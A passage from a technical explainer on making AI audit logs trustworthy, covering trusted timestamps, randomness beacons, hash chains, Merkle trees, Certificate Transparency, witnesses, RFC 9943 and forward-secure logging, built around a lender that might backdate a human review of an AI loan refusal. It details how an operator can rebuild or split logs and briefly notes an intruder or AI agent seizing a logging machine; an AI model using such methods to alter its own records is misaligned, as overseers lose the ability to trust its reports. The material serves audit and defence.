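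Haber and Stornetta also proposed a routine that needs fewer timestamps and would suit AI logs. A company can add the hash of each document to a daily log and timestamp only that log in the evening. For the lender, one hash timestamped on the evening of 3 March would cover every loan decision made that day. The auditor could not tell the exact minute a record was made but could still rule out September. If the company logs every document this way, it commits to their contents before anyone can know which will turn out to be incriminating.

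### Anchoring a hash in Bitcoin

A public blockchain can replace the newspaper. Bitcoin is a shared ledger of blocks, each containing the hash of the block before it. Competing computers called miners add a new block about every ten minutes. Each block's header holds a time and a hash that commits to every transaction in the block.

OpenTimestamps, an open-source system that Todd announced in 2016, uses this to timestamp files free of charge:

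1. The user's software hashes the file and sends a value derived from it to public servers.
2. The servers combine everything they received within one second into a single value and pass it to a "calendar" server.
3. The calendar server combines many such values and puts the result into one Bitcoin transaction.
4. When a miner has included the transaction in a block, the user downloads a proof, which is a list of simple operations: add these bytes, hash, add those bytes, hash again.
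5. The auditor applies the operations to the file's hash and compares the result with the block header in the auditor's own copy of the blockchain.

The calendar servers cannot forge a timestamp, because a proof is valid only if its operations lead to the block header. A server can go offline before the user has downloaded the complete proof, so the software uses two by default, and either one can complete the proof. After the download, the proof works without any calendar server.

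The miner who makes a Bitcoin block sets its timestamp. Todd puts the timestamp's likely error at two or three hours and considers it almost certainly right to within a day. *Interpreting nTime for the purpose of Bitcoin-attested timestamps* (Todd, 2016), a message to Bitcoin's developers, works out how to allow for miners who backdate their blocks. The auditor takes the latest time in the block and the *N* − 1 blocks after it, then adds two hours for honest clock errors. The result is wrong only if dishonest miners made all *N* blocks. Todd puts the chance of that at *qᴺ*, where *q* is the dishonest miners' share of the computing power. With a 20 per cent share and six blocks, the chance is about 1 in 16,000.

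Another developer, Tom Harding, objected that the formula covers only an unbroken run of luck, when dishonest miners could also work on a separate chain until it was long enough. Todd agreed that the formula assumes miners who won't give up income to create a false timestamp. But the separate chain would deceive only an auditor whose copy of the blockchain did not match the main one. An auditor who checks a March timestamp against an up-to-date copy in September faces little risk from it.

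An error of a few hours doesn't matter when the choice is between March and September, but it would if the dispute were about whether the review came before or after a 14:05 email. Bitcoin also lacks the legal advantage of a qualified timestamp, because no qualified provider signs its blocks. EU law now recognises "qualified electronic ledgers", but one requirement in Better Regulation's *Article 45l Requirements for qualified electronic ledgers* (2024) is that qualified providers create and manage them, and anonymous miners are not qualified providers.

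The lender could use both methods. The token gives the time to the second, and the Bitcoin proof is a check on the authority. If somebody later bribed the authority to backdate a token to March, there would be no matching Bitcoin proof from March.

### Showing that an entry is not older than it claims

A timestamp token of 14:02:40 proves that the signed entry existed by then, but software could have prepared and signed it at nine that morning, before the AI system refused the loan. A lender that wanted tidy records might produce "reviewed" entries in advance and release one after each refusal.

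A beacon can show the earliest time a record could have been signed. It is a public source, such as drand, that regularly publishes values nobody could predict. If the signed bytes contain a value that the beacon first published at 14:02:00, nobody can have signed them before then. The value has to be in the signed part of the entry, since anyone could add a new value to the unsigned part of an old record.

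For the loan entry, the two bounds fit together like this:

- At 14:02:00 the beacon publishes a value *r*.
- The lender's software writes *r* into the entry, and Osei's key signs the entry.
- The software sends the hash of the signature to the timestamp authority, which returns a token marked 14:02:40.

Writing *t* for the moment of signing, the auditor can conclude that

14:02:00 ≤ *t* ≤ 14:02:40

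The signature must have been made between *r* and the token, because the signature covers *r* and the token covers the signature. This leaves a window of forty seconds, from 14:02:00 to 14:02:40. If the token states an accuracy of one second, the window extends to 14:02:41.

The lower bound depends on the beacon keeping each value secret until publication. If the people who run it gave next week's values to the lender, the lender could sign next week's entries today. If each entry includes values from two independent beacons, the lender would need early access to both.

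A beacon value does not prevent backdating, because beacons keep their old values public for auditors to check. A forger in September can look up the value for 3 March, 14:02:00, and copy it into a new entry. The table gives the range of possible signing times for each set of evidence.

| Outside evidence for the loan entry | Signed no earlier than | Signed no later than |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unknown | The handover in September |
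| Beacon value of 3 March, 14:02:00 | 3 March, 14:02:00 | The handover in September |
| Token of 3 March, 14:02:40 | Unknown | 3 March, 14:02:40 |
| Both of these | 3 March, 14:02:00 | 3 March, 14:02:40 |
| The March beacon value and a token of 10 September | 3 March, 14:02:00 | 10 September |

In the last row, a lender learns of the audit and has its whole log timestamped on 10 September. The authority is honest and the token is valid, but the token proves only that the entry existed on 10 September. It would be just as valid for an entry made up on 9 September as for one written on 3 March. The date also falls after Osei's certificate expired on 30 June, so the token doesn't help show that the key was entitled to sign. A checking tool may still report "timestamp valid", so the auditor has to read the date in the timestamp.

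No honest authority can issue the missing March token in September. If the lender sent nothing out in March, the auditor has to look for other traces from that time.

### What the forty seconds leave open

The bounds show when the entry was signed, not when the review took place. Osei might have reviewed the refusal at 14:01, the day before, or never, and the entry would still have been signed within the same forty seconds. Similarly, if someone writes an honest late note on 10 March about a review on 3 March, its token is dated 10 March. The token confirms that the note is late, but the date of the review still rests on the writer's word.

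Haber and Stornetta saw one exception, where the timestamp is part of the event and so dates the event too. Their example is a telephone switch that needs linking data from the previous call before it can connect the next, which gives each call a fixed place in the sequence. An AI agent's gateway could do something similar by refusing to send an email until a token for the email's record has arrived, but a person can read a loan file without waiting for a token.

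The operator can also prepare and timestamp several versions of a record. Todd gives the example of a colleague who said one thing in a chat and now claims to have said another. A timestamped chat log doesn't prove what the colleague said, because its owner could have timestamped two conflicting logs last year and kept both.

On 3 March the lender could likewise sign one entry marked "reviewed and upheld" and another marked "refused automatically", and get a token for each. In September it could then show the auditor whichever entry helps, with a genuine token. The authority saw only two unrelated hashes, so it could not have noticed the conflict, and RFC 3161 forbids it to name the requester in the token. An authority that bills its customers may know how many tokens the lender bought, and an auditor could compare that number with the number of entries, but a free public service keeps no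 such count.

Timestamping a whole day's log at once makes this trick harder. To keep a free choice between two versions of each of twenty refusals, a lender would have to timestamp 2²⁰ logs, or about a million. But a lender that expects questions about human review may need only two, the true log and one in which somebody reviewed everything. Todd points out that a forger must have known beforehand which statements would matter. Timestamping therefore protects an ordinary chat between colleagues much better than a record that regulators are known to inspect.

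### Committing to a plan before the outcome

The trick works because nobody outside knows how many versions exist or which one should count. An operator can remove that doubt by publicly registering its plan before it knows the result. Chettupalli and Dingari (2026) designed such a procedure in *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps*. Agent skills are folders of instructions and scripts that an AI agent reads when a task calls for them. Public directories list hundreds of thousands of skills, and some directories test a skill before listing it by running an agent on the same tasks with and without the skill.

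Whoever runs such a test, the proctor, could cheat by choosing tasks that suit the skill, by stopping when the score looks good, or by running many tests and publishing the best. The procedure, published in November 2026, prevents these by fixing the order of events in a public log that nobody can rewrite:

1. **Registration.** The directory logs the hash of the skill and the identity of the agent that will take the test.
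2. **Commitment.** The proctor picks a secret number and logs a hash of three things: the secret, some random padding, and the rules of the test. The rules include the pass mark, the maximum number of tasks, and which future beacon value the test will use.
3. **Beacon.** The beacon publishes that value. A hash of the secret and the beacon value together becomes the seed from which software generates the tasks.
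4. **Reveal.** After the test, the proctor publishes the secret and the padding. Anyone can recompute the logged hash, the seed, the tasks and the decision.

The skill's author had to register the skill before the tasks existed, so it cannot contain answers chosen for those tasks. The agent cannot predict the tasks because it doesn't know the secret.

With a commitment alone, a proctor who had seen the skill could privately try thousands of secrets and commit to one that produced easy tasks. The beacon value makes this search useless because the tasks also depend on that number, which doesn't exist yet when the proctor commits.

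Selective revealing fails because the log is public, so a proctor who abandons a disappointing test leaves a commitment with no published result. The procedure also counts every commitment as an attempt, finished or not, and makes passing harder as attempts add up. In Chettupalli and Dingari's simulations, a useless skill submitted twenty times passed at least once in 42.4 per cent of cases when each test was judged on its own, and in 2.4 per cent under their rule.

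The procedure does not stop a proctor from secretly giving the number to the skill's author. Chettupalli and Dingari suggest dividing the secret among several proctors or keeping it inside protected hardware. Readers also cannot tell from the published transcripts whether the named model produced them.

The lender could follow the same order. Each evening it would log a hash of the day's full list of refusals and the rule that a person will review ten of them. A beacon value published afterwards would determine which ten, and the lender would log exactly one result for each by a set deadline. In September the auditor could recompute which loans needed a review, see whether any had no result, and reject any second version. This works for reviews the lender can plan, but nobody can commit to anything in advance of an unexpected event, such as an agent deleting a customer's file.

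## Can an operator rewrite its own log without being caught?

Osei's entry is one of thousands in a log that the lender keeps, and the lender could forge an entry and regenerate the whole log to match. The auditor can catch this only if someone outside the lender kept some record of the old version.

### Hash chains

In a hash chain, write *eᵢ* for the content of entry *i* and *hᵢ* for its hash, which also covers the hash of the entry before:

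*hᵢ* = H(*hᵢ₋₁* ‖ *i* ‖ *eᵢ*)

The sign ‖ joins the pieces into one string, and *h₀* is a fixed starting value. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that decides what AI agents may do and records each decision in such a chain. Its checking tool recomputes the hashes from the start and reports the first break.

Suppose entry 500 in the lender's log reads "refused automatically" and somebody changes it to "reviewed by J. Osei". The entry's hash, *h₅₀₀*, changes, but entry 501 still contains the old hash, so the check fails there. The editor can put the new hash into entry 501, but that changes *h₅₀₁*, so the check fails at entry 502. To hide the edit, the editor has to recompute every hash from *h₅₀₀* to the end of the log.

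Rewriting a log takes an operator very little work. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder for AI agents' actions that took a median of 48 microseconds to write an entry with its hash. At that speed, an operator could rebuild 100,000 entries in about five seconds.

The researchers also edited a log of 10,000 entries at ten different positions, leaving the later hashes unchanged, as a careless forger might. The chain exposed nine of the ten edits and missed the one to the last entry, because no later entry contained its hash. A competent forger would instead record a second version of the log from a given point onward, with its own matching hashes. When the researchers did this, the chain exposed none of the ten forgeries. The checker detected all ten after comparing the log with hashes that the recorder had earlier published on a blockchain.

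An outsider can detect a changed entry by keeping just one hash from later in the log. Suppose the log had 2,000 entries on 31 March and the lender sent *h₂₀₀₀* to the regulator that evening. If the lender changes entry 500 in September and recomputes the rest, its new *h₂₀₀₀* will differ from the regulator's. The regulator's copy is only 32 bytes in a common hash format, and it protects all 2,000 entries, but not any added later.

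An operator sometimes has a good reason to remove data, such as a customer's legal right to deletion. In *aiAuthZ*, the hashes cover a digest of the sensitive content instead of the content itself, so the operator can erase that content from old entries and the chain still verifies. The erasure is recorded in its own entry. A lender using this design could not cite privacy law to justify rebuilding its log.

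### Rebuilding March in September

Now suppose that no outsider kept a hash. The lender holds the signing keys, including Osei's, and sets its own clock. In September its software does the following:

1. It copies entries 1 to 499 unchanged.
2. It writes a new entry 500, "reviewed by J. Osei", dates it 3 March, 14:02, and signs it with Osei's key.
3. It copies the content and date of each later entry, puts in the new hash of the entry before, and signs the result again.
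4. It deletes the old log.

The auditor receives a log in which every signature passes, every hash matches and the dates run in order. The lender can still sign with Osei's private key even though the certificate has expired. Only a later entry containing an outsider's signature over the old hashes would stop the lender.

In June 2026, the software developer Sahir showed that a valid hash chain does not prove when a log's entries were written. Sahir's *Your tamper-evident log can still be backdated. Here's what closes that* describes a session recorded with Sasana, an open-source library for logging AI sessions. Every entry was dated 1 January 2020, although the software had just written them. Sasana's checking tool reported the session as "INTACT", with a valid hash chain and no errors. It also classed the session as "NON_AUTHORITATIVE_EVIDENCE" because no outside party had confirmed the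 dates, but a reader who read only the first line of the output would have missed this.

Sahir's remedy is to send the hash of the session's opening entry to an outside timestamp authority. The software writes the returned token into that entry and continues the chain from it, so nobody can replace the token without breaking every later link. This prevents an operator from inventing a whole session and dating it to 2020. But the operator could still keep the genuine opening entry and token and rebuild everything after them, because the software sends out only the opening entry's hash. To prevent this, it would also have to send out the session's last hash.

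The auditor should check the token separately. According to Sahir, the library's own command confirms that the token contains the right hash but does not check the authority's signature. If the software cannot reach the authority, it records the session without a token, and the checking tool marks the token test as skipped instead of failed.

### Merkle trees

A hash chain is inconvenient for an auditor who wants to check one entry. To check entry 500 against the regulator's *h₂₀₀₀*, the auditor needs the 1,500 entries after it, most of them about other customers. With a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes whose top value commits to every entry, the auditor needs only about a dozen hashes and doesn't see other customers' loans.

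Take a log of eight entries, with the loan entry as number 6. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, remains:

```
                     root
               /             \
         h1234                 h5678
        /     \               /     \
     h12       h34         h56       h78
    /   \     /   \       /   \     /   \
   h1   h2   h3   h4     h5   h6   h7   h8
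```

Here h56 is the hash of h5 and h6 joined together, and so on up the tree. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) defines a tree of this kind that also works when the number of entries is not a power of two. In that tree, an entry is hashed with a 0 byte in front and a pair of hashes with a 1 byte in front, so that a forger can't present a pair of hashes as an entry.

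**An inclusion proof** shows that an entry is in the log. For entry 6 it consists of three hashes: h5, h78 and h1234. The auditor then computes

- h6 from the loan entry itself
- h56 = H(1 ‖ h5 ‖ h6)
- h5678 = H(1 ‖ h56 ‖ h78)
- root = H(1 ‖ h1234 ‖ h5678)

and compares the result with the root in a log head that an outsider kept. If they match, the entry is in that log. A changed entry would produce a different h6 and so a different root.

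The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. Twenty levels hold 2²⁰ (1,048,576) entries, so the auditor needs about twenty hashes for a log of a million entries. At 32 bytes per hash, that is about 640 bytes.

**A consistency proof** shows that a newer version of the log still begins with everything in an older version, in the same order. Suppose the regulator kept the root from when the log had six entries, which was H(1 ‖ h1234 ‖ h56), and the log now has eight. The lender supplies h1234, h56 and h78. From h1234 and h56 the auditor recomputes the old root. Adding h78 gives the new root:

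new root = H(1 ‖ h1234 ‖ H(1 ‖ h56 ‖ h78))

Both calculations use the same h1234 and h56, so both versions contain the same first six entries. If the lender had altered entry 6 in the meantime, no set of hashes would produce both roots. According to Laurie and colleagues, a consistency proof for a log of *n* entries needs at most log₂ *n* + 1 hashes, with the logarithm rounded up. For a million entries, that is at most 21 hashes.

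### Certificate Transparency

The largest use of these proofs is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. A certification authority can issue a certificate for a bank's website to a criminal, by mistake or on purpose, and the bank would have no way of knowing. Certificate Transparency makes certificates public so that the bank can find out. It works as follows:

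1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a draft of it to several logs.
2. Each log checks that the draft leads back to a root it accepts. It returns a signed certificate timestamp, which contains the log's identity, the time at which it accepted the draft, and a signature that also covers the certificate's contents.
3. The authority puts these timestamps into the final certificate. Browsers reject a certificate without them.
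4. Each log adds the certificate to its Merkle tree and signs a new head with the time, the number of entries and the root.
5. Monitors, which anyone may run, download every new entry, recompute the root and alert website owners to certificates they did not request.

The signed timestamp commits the log's operator to adding the certificate within a fixed period, called the maximum merge delay, which is typically up to 24 hours. Because the log sets the time, the timestamp can also be used to check the date that the certificate authority wrote. This matters because authorities have backdated web certificates, as a later section describes.

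A log could sign a promise to add a certificate and then never add it. Anyone holding the timestamp can expose this by asking for an inclusion proof after the delay has passed. But Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, found no browser that asks for one itself, partly because the request would reveal to the log which websites a person visits. For users who have opted in, Chrome instead sends a random sample of certificates to a monitor at Google, which checks them. If each rogue certificate has a chance *p* of entering the sample, the chance of catching at least one of *n* is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1 per cent sample and 100 rogue certificates, the chance is 63 per cent.

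Browsers also require timestamps from at least two logs, but the attacker chooses which two, and this limits the protection. Treitz counts seven trusted log operators for Chrome. Any two dishonest operators can hide a certificate together, so the system needs at least six of the seven to be honest, or at least not to cooperate.

Log operators have also broken their promises without committing fraud. Let's Encrypt (2025), a non-profit certification authority, reports several incidents in which important logs exceeded their maximum merge delay. Browser makers can stop trusting a log for this, which disrupts everyone who depends on it. A newer type of log, which Filippo Valsorda proposed in 2023, eliminates the delay.

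### Split views and witnesses

An operator can defeat both kinds of proof by keeping two logs, which is called a split view. Suppose the lender runs a Merkle-tree log. On the evening of 3 March, it sends the regulator a signed head for a version in which the loan entry reads "refused automatically". It also signs a head for a second version, in which the entry reads "reviewed by J. Osei". From then on it extends both, sending the regulator heads from the first and showing the auditor the second in September. Each sees a log that only grows.

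The auditor can expose the scheme by asking the regulator for its head of 3 March. The two heads have the same number of entries but different roots, and both carry the lender's signature, so the lender cannot deny having run two versions of the log. If the heads had different sizes, the auditor would ask for a consistency proof, which the lender could not supply.

Engineers call this comparison of heads "gossip". Laurie and colleagues do not define a method for it, and state that without one, users must treat each log as a trusted third party. *VCT* (2026) applies gossip to conversations with AI models. A user's phone and laptop exchange the latest roots for the account over an encrypted channel. If the roots differ, the provider has shown the two devices different histories. The system has to suspend new conversations while the devices compare. *Fortress* (2026) proposes replacing a bulletin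 board that everyone must trust with the contacts people already have, for example in a messaging app.

Treitz used automated proof software to examine whether such comparisons identify the guilty party. Comparing heads correctly identifies a log that shows split views. It does not reveal whether a certification authority issued a rogue certificate, because a head contains no certificate. Sending the certificate and its timestamps to an honest monitor exposes both the log and the authority. Likewise, a regulator that kept only the March head could prove that the lender ran two logs, but it would need a copy of the original loan entry to prove what the entry said.

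Comparison depends on the auditor and the regulator contacting each other. Witnesses remove that step by checking heads before anyone relies on them. The specification *tlog witness* sets out the procedure:

1. The log sends the witness its new head and a consistency proof.
2. The witness checks the proof against the last head it recorded for that log.
3. If the proof is valid, the witness returns a signature on the new head together with the time.

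An honest witness will sign only one of the lender's two versions, because no consistency proof connects them. The witness never needs to see the entries, so the lender can keep its customers' data private. The time on the signature also shows that every entry the head covers was made by then.

A companion specification, *tlog cosignature*, lets users require signatures from a set number of witnesses before they accept a head. With *N* witnesses and a requirement of *q* signatures, two conflicting heads need 2*q* signatures, so at least 2*q* − *N* witnesses must have signed both. With five witnesses, one dishonest witness can be enough for a split view if the auditor requires three signatures, but the lender needs three dishonest witnesses if the auditor requires four. The auditor should also choose the list of witnesses, since the lender could otherwise list five that it runs itself.

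Some designs build this check into the record. The IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a July draft, would include the outside signatures and the inclusion proof in each web certificate.

### The time between heads

Suppose the lender sends a head to its witnesses every evening at 18:00. Between 14:02 and 18:00 on 3 March, nobody outside the lender holds a hash that covers the loan entry. The lender can change the entry, delete it or add another, recompute the hashes, and send a head that matches the new version. After 18:00, any change will conflict with the head the witnesses hold. The lender therefore has at most the interval between heads to rewrite an entry undetected.

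A shorter interval costs more if the operator pays for each head it publishes. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated the cost of publishing heads for 100,000 entries on Ethereum, a public blockchain, and on a cheaper network built on top of it. They measured the computing charge and assumed typical prices and one entry per second.

| Entries per head | Longest time for rewriting | Cost on the secondary network | Cost on Ethereum |
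|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 1 minute 40 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

How often to publish a hash of the log depends on how soon someone might want to change it. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots that take instructions from language models, suggests publishing one after every privileged action in high-risk use, but only at the end of each mission in a low-risk simulator. For loan reviews, a hash published each evening would expose changes made after a complaint arrives weeks later. It would not expose a change made that same afternoon by a manager who notices at 15:00 that nobody reviewed a 14:02 refusal.

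An operator can also lengthen the interval between heads. If something goes wrong at 17:30, the lender might report a network fault and publish nothing until the next day. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that somebody has to watch for late heads. Certificate Transparency makes them easy to notice by requiring that a log always be able to supply a head no older than its merge delay. If no certificates arrive, the log signs the same root again with a new timestamp. Under a similar rule, the lender would have to explain a missing head even on a day with no new entries.

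Old heads lengthen the gap in another way. A certificate log may take the full merge delay to add a certificate, and may then serve a head that is as old as the delay. Laurie and colleagues therefore calculate that someone could use a rogue certificate for up to twice the delay before auditors can see it, or 48 hours if the delay is 24 hours.

### RFC 9943

Certificate Transparency handles only certificates. RFC 9943 (Birkholz et al., 2026), an IETF standard, extends the approach to signed statements of any kind. Its examples, such as test results, release approvals and patch logs, come from software supply chains, but the log can record a statement without interpreting its content. A later section covers formats proposed for AI agents.

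A *signed statement* has a payload, a header and the issuer's signature over both. The header must name the issuer and the subject. For the loan entry, the issuer might be the lender's credit department and the subject might be the loan application number. If the payload is too large or too sensitive to send, the issuer can sign and submit a hash of it instead.

The issuer, or someone acting for it, submits the statement to a *transparency service*, which runs the log. The service then takes these steps:

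1. It confirms that the sender may submit statements.
2. It verifies the issuer's signature and checks that the required header fields are present. If the issuer uses a certificate of the usual internet kind, the service must follow the chain all the way to a root that it currently accepts.
3. It applies its registration policy, which contains any further rules, such as which issuers it accepts or which fields they must fill in.
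4. It adds the statement to the log.
5. It returns a registration receipt, at once or later, but never before the statement is in the log.

The service must log its registration policy and its list of trust anchors as signed statements. It may change them at any time, but it must apply the latest version in the log. Suppose someone at the service accepts a forged root for an hour on 3 March so that the lender can register entries under it. If the service logs the change to its list, the change stays in the log, and an auditor who repeats the checks in September will find it. If the service accepts the root without logging the change, the auditor will find an entry that should have failed the checks.

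The first policy is an exception because there is no earlier policy to check it against. A service may start with a built-in policy, accept its first statement as the policy without checking it, or let an administrator set one through a secure interface. Birkholz and colleagues prefer methods that use only registered statements, since auditors can check these without special knowledge of the service.

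#### What a registration receipt contains

A registration receipt is an inclusion proof with the service's signature. The example in RFC 9943 is for a log of eight statements and contains three hashes, like the proof for the loan entry above. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) defines the format and recommends leaving the root out of the receipt, so that the checking software has to compute it from the statement and the hashes before it can check the signature. If the receipt contained the root, a badly written program might find a valid signature on the root and never test whether the statement belongs to that tree.

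Anyone with the service's public key can check a receipt without contacting the service. RFC 9943 also allows a user to check only the receipt and trust that the service verified the issuer's signature. An auditor who wants to know whether Osei's key signed the loan entry should make sure the tool checks both the receipt and the signature.

The receipt may not show a date. RFC 9943 defines the registration time as the time when the service added the statement to its log. But neither standard requires a receipt to include a time, and Steele and colleagues leave the details of time fields to others, so services that follow the rules can issue receipts with or without a signed time. If the lender's receipt has no time, the auditor can ask for an inclusion proof against a head that witnesses signed on 3 March. The order of entries is a weak guide to when issuers signed them, because an issuer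 can sign a statement long before submitting it.

Each receipt contains the size of the log, so it can disclose more than the operator intended. Steele and colleagues point out that if a company used a log only for data breach notices, every receipt would reveal how many notices came before it.

#### What the standard leaves open

RFC 9943 requires that the log only grow and that everyone with access see the same sequence. Whoever builds the service chooses the data structure and has to prove that it has these properties. Services must support inclusion proofs, but consistency proofs are optional. The builder also decides the policy, how senders identify themselves, how users find keys, and how to revoke a stolen key. An auditor who hears that a log complies with RFC 9943 still has to ask whether it has witnesses, how often it publishes heads, and where it records the time.

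The auditor also has to check who runs the service, because the standard does not prevent the lender from running its own. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log inside the operator's own systems may show tampering, but others must still trust the operator. If nobody outside the lender keeps the log's heads or receipts, the lender can rebuild a Merkle tree in September as easily as a hash chain.

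According to Microsoft's documentation, its Signing Transparency Ledger, which records software signatures, checks statements and signs receipts inside protected hardware, so Microsoft's own staff cannot bypass the policy without breaking into that hardware. As in the standard, a timestamp in the receipt is optional. The documentation also describes how a dishonest operator could still erase records. After a serious failure, an operator can start a successor service from the old ledger, and using an early copy would erase everything registered since that copy was made.

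The remedy is to keep old receipts and check that the successor's ledger still contains the statements they cover. A rollback can be legitimate, because RFC 9943 lets a service whose signing key was stolen roll back its log to a point before the theft. Either way, the auditor could tell from the lender's March receipt that an entry had disappeared, and the service would have to explain why.

### False statements registered on time

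Registration would defeat one trick from the previous section, in which the lender got separate timestamps for "reviewed and upheld" and "refused automatically" and later showed only one. If the lender has to register every statement about a loan in one log under the loan's number, the auditor can list them all and find both versions. To make an honest correction, the lender registers a new statement under the same number, and the old one stays visible.

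But the lender decides what to submit. It could register the second version under another number or with another service, or leave out an awkward entry. Zhao proves that signatures, hash chains and independent copies of log heads cannot reveal an action the operator never recorded. Birkholz and colleagues advise users to reject any statement that has no receipt from a service they trust. This would guard against a loan entry that first appears in September, but not against a missing one.

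A service will also register a false statement. Suppose the lender's software writes "reviewed by J. Osei" after every refusal, whether or not anyone opened the file, and registers each entry within a minute. The service checks that the signature is valid and comes from an issuer it accepts, then returns a receipt. That evening, five honest witnesses sign the log's head.

According to Birkholz and colleagues, registering a statement proves only that the issuer produced it. To find out whether Osei reviewed the loan, the auditor needs other evidence, such as the document system's record of who opened the applicant's file that afternoon.

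## What happens when a signing key is stolen or its algorithm is broken?

The auditor's checks so far assume that only people entitled to use Osei's key can sign with it. That assumption fails if a thief copies the private key or someone computes it from the public key. The attacker can then sign any text with any date.

### A theft and three records

Suppose an intruder copied Osei's private key and the lender took a month to notice:

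- **3 March:** Osei signs the loan entry, record A. A timestamp authority returns a token marked 14:02:40.
- **10 March:** Osei signs record B, about another loan. The lender's software fails to get a token.
- **2 April:** The intruder copies the key.
- **20 April:** The intruder signs record C, about a third loan, and dates it 5 March.
- **4 May:** The lender discovers the break-in.
- **5 May:** The lender's certification authority revokes the certificate.

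In September the auditor receives three records with valid signatures and dates in March. B is genuine and C is forged, but the auditor can't tell which is which from the files. The theft therefore casts doubt on every signature made with the key, including those dated before 2 April. Record A is the exception because its token shows that the signature existed a month before the thief had the key.

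A log head that witnesses signed on the evening of 10 March would also let a checker accept B, and C would be missing from that version of the log.

### The date of the theft

Figuera's rule in Sello accepts any record logged before the key was revoked, so it can accept records forged after the key was stolen. Suppose the intruder signed a fourth record on 20 April and got a genuine token for it the same day. The record passes because its token is earlier than the revocation on 5 May. The auditor should instead set the cutoff at the last moment when the key was certainly still safe, which here is no later than 2 April.

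The certificate standard by Cooper and colleagues lets an authority include an "invalidity date" in a revocation list entry. This is the known or suspected date of the key's compromise, and it may be earlier than the revocation date. Here the lender runs the authority and has an interest in which date it gives. It could disown an awkward entry from March by dating the theft to February, or keep a convenient one by dating the theft to late April. The auditor should look for independent evidence of the date, such as an outside investigator's report on the break-in.

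Sometimes nobody can tell when a key was stolen. In October 2026 a researcher found that outsiders could obtain the private keys of eight certificates belonging to eMudhra, a certification authority that the major browsers trusted. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) explains that the researcher proved this by signing a short message with each key and reported it on 17 October. The signatures show that somebody outside eMudhra could use the keys by that day, but not whether anyone else had used them earlier. Markovic (2026), in *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone*, reported that recovering the keys took less than a second. A thief with such a key can also issue new certificates in other people's names and choose the date from which those certificates are valid.

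Firefox and Chrome blocked the certificates on 17 October, Apple on the 19th and Microsoft on the 20th. eMudhra also revoked them, but many programs ignore revocation information and keep trusting a certificate until somebody updates the software. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) describes a block on the keys, which covered every certificate that used them. An auditor who applied the same block to old records would reject record A along with record C.

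### Erasing old keys

If the lender sends out a head every evening at 18:00, an intruder who steals the key at 16:20 can still rewrite the 14:02 entry. Forward security prevents this by ensuring that a thief cannot use the current key to forge records from earlier periods.

Bellare and Yee (1997) proposed a way to achieve it in *Forward Integrity for Secure Audit Logs*. The logging machine tags each entry with a message authentication code, or MAC, a short value computed from the entry and a secret key. Anyone who has the same key can recompute the tag and compare. With a new key every hour, the scheme would run like this:

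1. At midnight the logging machine and a separate verifier share a random secret key, *K₁*.
2. During hour *i* the machine numbers each entry and tags it with *Kᵢ*.
3. At the end of the hour it computes the next key, *Kᵢ₊₁* = H(*Kᵢ*).
4. It erases *Kᵢ*.

Bellare and Yee derive the next key with a pseudorandom function, which serves the same purpose here as a hash.

An intruder who breaks in at 16:20 finds *K₁₇*, the key in use since 16:00. The intruder can use it to falsify anything logged since then and to compute every later key. The 14:02 entry carries a tag made with *K₁₅*, and to get that key the intruder would have to run the hash function backwards twice. The verifier, who holds *K₁*, hashes it fourteen times to get *K₁₅* and checks the tag.

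Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, change the key after every entry and add encryption and a hash chain. A separate trusted machine keeps a copy of the first key. Leaving out some labels, the logging machine handles entry *i*, with content *eᵢ* and key *Aᵢ*, as follows:

1. It hashes *Aᵢ* to get an encryption key and encrypts *eᵢ* with it, which gives *cᵢ*.
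2. It extends the chain: *hᵢ* = H(*hᵢ₋₁* ‖ *cᵢ*).
3. It tags the result: *zᵢ* = MAC(*Aᵢ*, *hᵢ*).
4. It computes *Aᵢ₊₁* = H(*Aᵢ*) and erases both *Aᵢ* and the encryption key.

The intruder can't read earlier entries either, because their encryption keys are gone. The trusted machine can recompute those keys and give an auditor the keys for selected entries. The auditor can then read those entries but can't forge their tags, because nobody can compute *Aᵢ* from an encryption key.

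An intruder can still delete entries. Removing one from the middle breaks the chain, but cutting off the end leaves a shorter log in which every tag is valid. Schneier and Kelsey have the machine write a closing entry when it finishes a log normally, so a log without one is suspicious, though a power cut has the same effect. *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (Ma and Tsudik, 2009) replaces the separate tags with a single one that combines all tags so far. An intruder who cuts the log short can't work out the combined tag for the entries that remain.

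### An operator who kept the first key

Forward security protects earlier log entries from an intruder or AI agent that later takes control of the logging machine, but not from an operator who kept the first key, *K₁*. With *K₁*, the lender can recompute every later key and, in September, retag a rewritten version of the whole log. Giving *K₁* to an outside verifier does not prevent this, because the lender's machine also had the key and somebody could have copied it.

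No one can tell from the log whether the software erased its old keys. A copy can also survive by accident. If the lender takes a snapshot of the logging machine at 14:30, the snapshot may contain *K₁₅*, and whoever steals the snapshot can alter the 14:02 entry.

Both of these schemes depend on a shared secret, so anyone who can check the tags can also forge them. If an auditor who holds *K₁* finds a bad entry, the lender can claim that the auditor wrote it, and a court could not tell from the tags who did. *A Forward-Secure Digital Signature Scheme* (Bellare and Miner, 1999) avoids this with a public key that anyone can use to check entries but not to sign them. The public key stays the same for the life of the log, while the private key changes each period and the signer erases the old one. An operator who secretly kept the early private keys can still rewrite the log, so the lender's auditor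 would also need the outside heads.

### When anyone can compute the key

A signature is secure only while some mathematical problem remains too hard to solve. For an elliptic-curve signature, that problem is computing the private key from the public one. If somebody finds a fast way to do this, every key of that type is exposed, however well its owner guarded it, and revoking a key and issuing another of the same type does not help.

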